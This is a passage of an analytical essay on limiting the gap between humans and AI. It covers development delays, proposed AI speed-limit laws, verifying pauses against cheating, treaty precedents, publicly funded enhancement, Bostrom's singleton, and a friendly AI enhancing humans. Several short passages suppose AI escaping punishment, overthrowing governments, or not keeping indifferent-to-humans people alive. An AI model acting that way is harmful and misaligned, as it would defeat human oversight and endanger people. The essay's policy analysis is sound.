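| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | about 2 months | about 5 months | not estimated |

Lifland gives one range for waits of 60 to 90 days, and the table assigns its lower end to 60 days and its upper end to 90. All these figures come from versions of one model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model from 60 days ago can handle tasks about two thirds as long as the newest one can.

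Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two, but even that would do little for human enhancement. A delay of 126 days is about one sixtieth of the time a child takes to grow up.

### Speed limits in law

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a discussion draft in the US Congress called the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the current rate, METR's time horizon would double five times in that period, reaching 32 times its starting length before the limits applied.

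Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes recommendations from the state's governor that would let California cap the computing power a company may use for AI systems that do AI research, and order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. None of this is law yet, but the incoming governor has promised to pursue it.

A federal law would be harder to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But President Trump opposes binding rules. To override his veto, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats, and 290 in the House, where they will hold at least 250.

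A speed limit delays the gap but does not cap its size. If a law halved the AI system's growth rate from 1.0 to 0.5, the AI would still get seven times ahead of people improving at 0.02, but in about four years instead of two. A ban could cap the gap. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Under such a ban, people would still live with whatever AI the law allowed, which might already outperform them at most paid work.

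### Cheating and how to catch it

Developers have reason to fear that a rival will break any rule they follow. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They said the tools for a coordinated slowdown did not yet exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

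Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can make a small sacrifice without an agreement. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, the delay would use up half the lead. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock at the close of trading that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they clearly didn't see it as a disaster.

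A delay of several years would need agreement between governments. Lifland thinks learning to make superintelligence safe would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. The American and Chinese governments have shown little interest in an agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September call by saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The AI Futures Project has nonetheless drafted a plan for the two countries to pause frontier research together for a couple of years, with measures to prevent cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared parts of the plan to a fairy tale.

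Even a sincere agreement needs someone to check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original date for Anthropic's training run, and that the 14-day rule exempts safety research but lets the company decide what counts as safety research. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they could check dates and records. They would still have to judge borderline cases, such as an experiment that makes a model both safer and more capable.

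A cap on computing would be easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but they would also have to know what the chips were running. In the lock-step example, a cheat caught after a month would be about 8% ahead, and one caught after six months would be 63% ahead.

The penalty must also be large enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. If a company would gain $10 billion by cheating, and inspectors catch one cheat in five and confiscate the gain, the fine would have to exceed $40 billion. A worse problem, according to Cortese, is that a developer who built a self-improving system might be strong enough to escape punishment altogether. He suggests combining a treaty with a limited AI system that searches for secret projects, so that governments could stop them before they succeeded.

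### Earlier rules against dangerous or unfair technology

Rules against heritable gene editing have held fairly well. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and years passed without another confirmed birth. But most parents have had little reason to break these rules so far, because they could get any benefit editing offered more safely by choosing among embryos. If editing could add 50 IQ points, many more parents would want to break the rules.

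Hibbard cites the treaties on chemical and biological weapons as precedents, but their record is mixed. The 1972 biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while building a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The chemical weapons treaty, which took effect in 1997, has inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria joined in 2013, yet international investigators concluded that its forces used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

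The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without making countries equal. It let five states keep their weapons for the time being and required the other members not to acquire any. Four other countries now have them. AI may be harder to contain once someone has built it, because it earns its owners money, unlike a warhead, and because a developer can copy a finished model onto ordinary storage, whereas inspectors can look for reactors and enriched uranium.

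The ban on doping in sport is a closer parallel to a rule against enhancement, because athletes want an advantage over one another and each may suspect that rivals are cheating. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich et al., 2018) used an anonymous survey at the 2011 world athletics championships to estimate that about 44% of the athletes had doped in the previous year. Fewer than 1% of the drug tests there were positive. The estimate could be wrong, because the survey method relies on athletes following instructions, but the tests probably missed most of the cheating. An employer or examination board that tried to ban drugs that improve thinking would have less power to test people than sports officials do.

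### Public provision of enhancement

Governments could also limit the gap between people by paying for enhancement. People would come forward for it, so the government would not need to search for secret laboratories. Savulescu would start with the worst off, using cheap measures such as iodised salt. Benson-Tilsen's case for open access to genetic enhancement also lends some support to public funding.

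The cost would depend heavily on the method. At $100,000 per birth, a country with 3.6 million births a year would pay $360 billion a year to offer genetic enhancement to every child. AI assistance could cost far more. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, at list prices. Giving 260 million American adults that much for 250 working days a year would cost $156 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. Prices could fall a long way, but leading researchers would probably use more by then.

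Rich people could still buy more than the public programme provided. A government that wanted everyone to have the same enhancement would have to ban private extras, and would then face the same problems that sports officials have with doping. Public provision would probably do more to help the least enhanced people than to limit the most enhanced. The gap between people and AI would still depend on how effective the available enhancements were.

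### Competition and a single authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that competition could eliminate what people value even if nobody intended it. For example, one group of uploads might devote everything to work and making copies, while another spends some of its resources on friendship, art and rest. If the groups start equal in number, and the first grows at a continuous rate of 1.0 a year and the second at 0.9, the second will make up less than 1% of the total after 50 years.

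A government could protect the slower group by taxing the faster one. In this example, a tax that cut the faster group's growth rate by a tenth would be enough. But if only one country imposed the tax, its fast-growing uploads would lose ground to untaxed ones elsewhere, and eventually the country would too. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds of agent prosper. He thought this would require a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making authority at the top.

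A singleton need not be a dictatorship. Bostrom says in *What is a Singleton?* that it could contain many independent agents with different goals, like a democracy, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. A superintelligent machine acting as the singleton might enforce only a few basic conditions, such as security, and hardly affect daily life.

*The Selfish Machine* questions whether competition among AI systems would work like natural selection. It argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, and compares AI development to the domestication of animals. Dog breeders, for example, can favour gentleness over fitness for the wild. But breeders also compete with one another. If customers preferred the AI system that worked hardest, companies would have to supply it or lose business. Directed evolution could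 therefore still produce the result Bostrom feared, unless the companies agreed on limits.

A singleton could keep everyone else roughly equal in power, but it would have to be more powerful than all of them to stop every company, government and group of uploads from breaking the rules. Voters might control it, as they control police forces today, but their control would be weaker if the singleton enforced its rules with AI instead of officers who can refuse unlawful orders.

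Several parties could share the authority instead. For example, five countries could each hold a key to the enforcement system, with three keys required to use it. No single country could then turn the system against the others, but three could still act against the other two, and any three could block enforcement by refusing to take part.

### What constraint would cost

The factor of 18,000 in the lock-step example would also apply to medicines and other discoveries that people need. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if waiting for people to catch up postponed a complete cure by ten years, about six million more people would die. A slower approach could still save more lives overall if it prevented a catastrophe, but much of the harm would fall on people who would otherwise have been cured.

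Constraints also limit liberty. If a woman can improve her memory without endangering anyone, her neighbour's inability to afford the same enhancement seems a poor reason to forbid hers. The case for a ban is stronger if the enhancement would let her control him. Hibbard reports that many transhumanists, who favour improving humans by technology, regard regulation as interference in their rights. He replies that people already accept rules on dangerous machines such as artillery.

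Another complaint is the levelling-down objection, best known in the philosopher Derek Parfit's version. If equality were good in itself, he argued, there would be something good about blinding everyone who can see, because they would then be equal to the blind. Most people find this absurd, since the blinding would help nobody. Holding back superhuman AI or posthumans would be equally pointless if their advantages did no harm to others. But greater ability can bring power over others, and a limit could then make weaker people safer as well as more equal. A limit on AI that could overthrow a government would therefore be easier to justify than a limit on memory enhancement.

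### Enhancement from a friendly AI

Chalmers considers a route that requires less waiting. Developers would first build superhuman AI that valued human enhancement, and the AI would then raise people to its level, so humans would not have to develop the enhancement technology themselves.

Suppose the AI system in the lock-step example improved alone for ten years and became 18,000 times as capable as people. If it then paused and made people 20 times as capable each year, they would catch up in about 3.3 years. The system would forgo a factor of about 26 in capability instead of 18,000. No biological brain could plausibly change that much, so people would almost certainly have to upload, and it is unclear whether they would survive that.

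Whether people ever became equal to a superhuman AI system would depend on the system's values. It could decide that people were happier as they were, offer enhancement only to its owners, or keep improving itself faster than it enhanced people. Chalmers warns that an AI system that is neutral about human existence would not keep people alive in the long run. Even a system that wanted to fulfil human values might do so by changing those values. If developers instead gave the system human values of its own, it might compete with people for the things both wanted.

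Chalmers also considers Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, superhuman AI would become more moral as it improved and might well offer people equality. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that a being at any level of intelligence can value almost anything. If Hume was right, people would need to get the AI's values right before the ten years began, because by the end they would have no way to make it share what it had gained.
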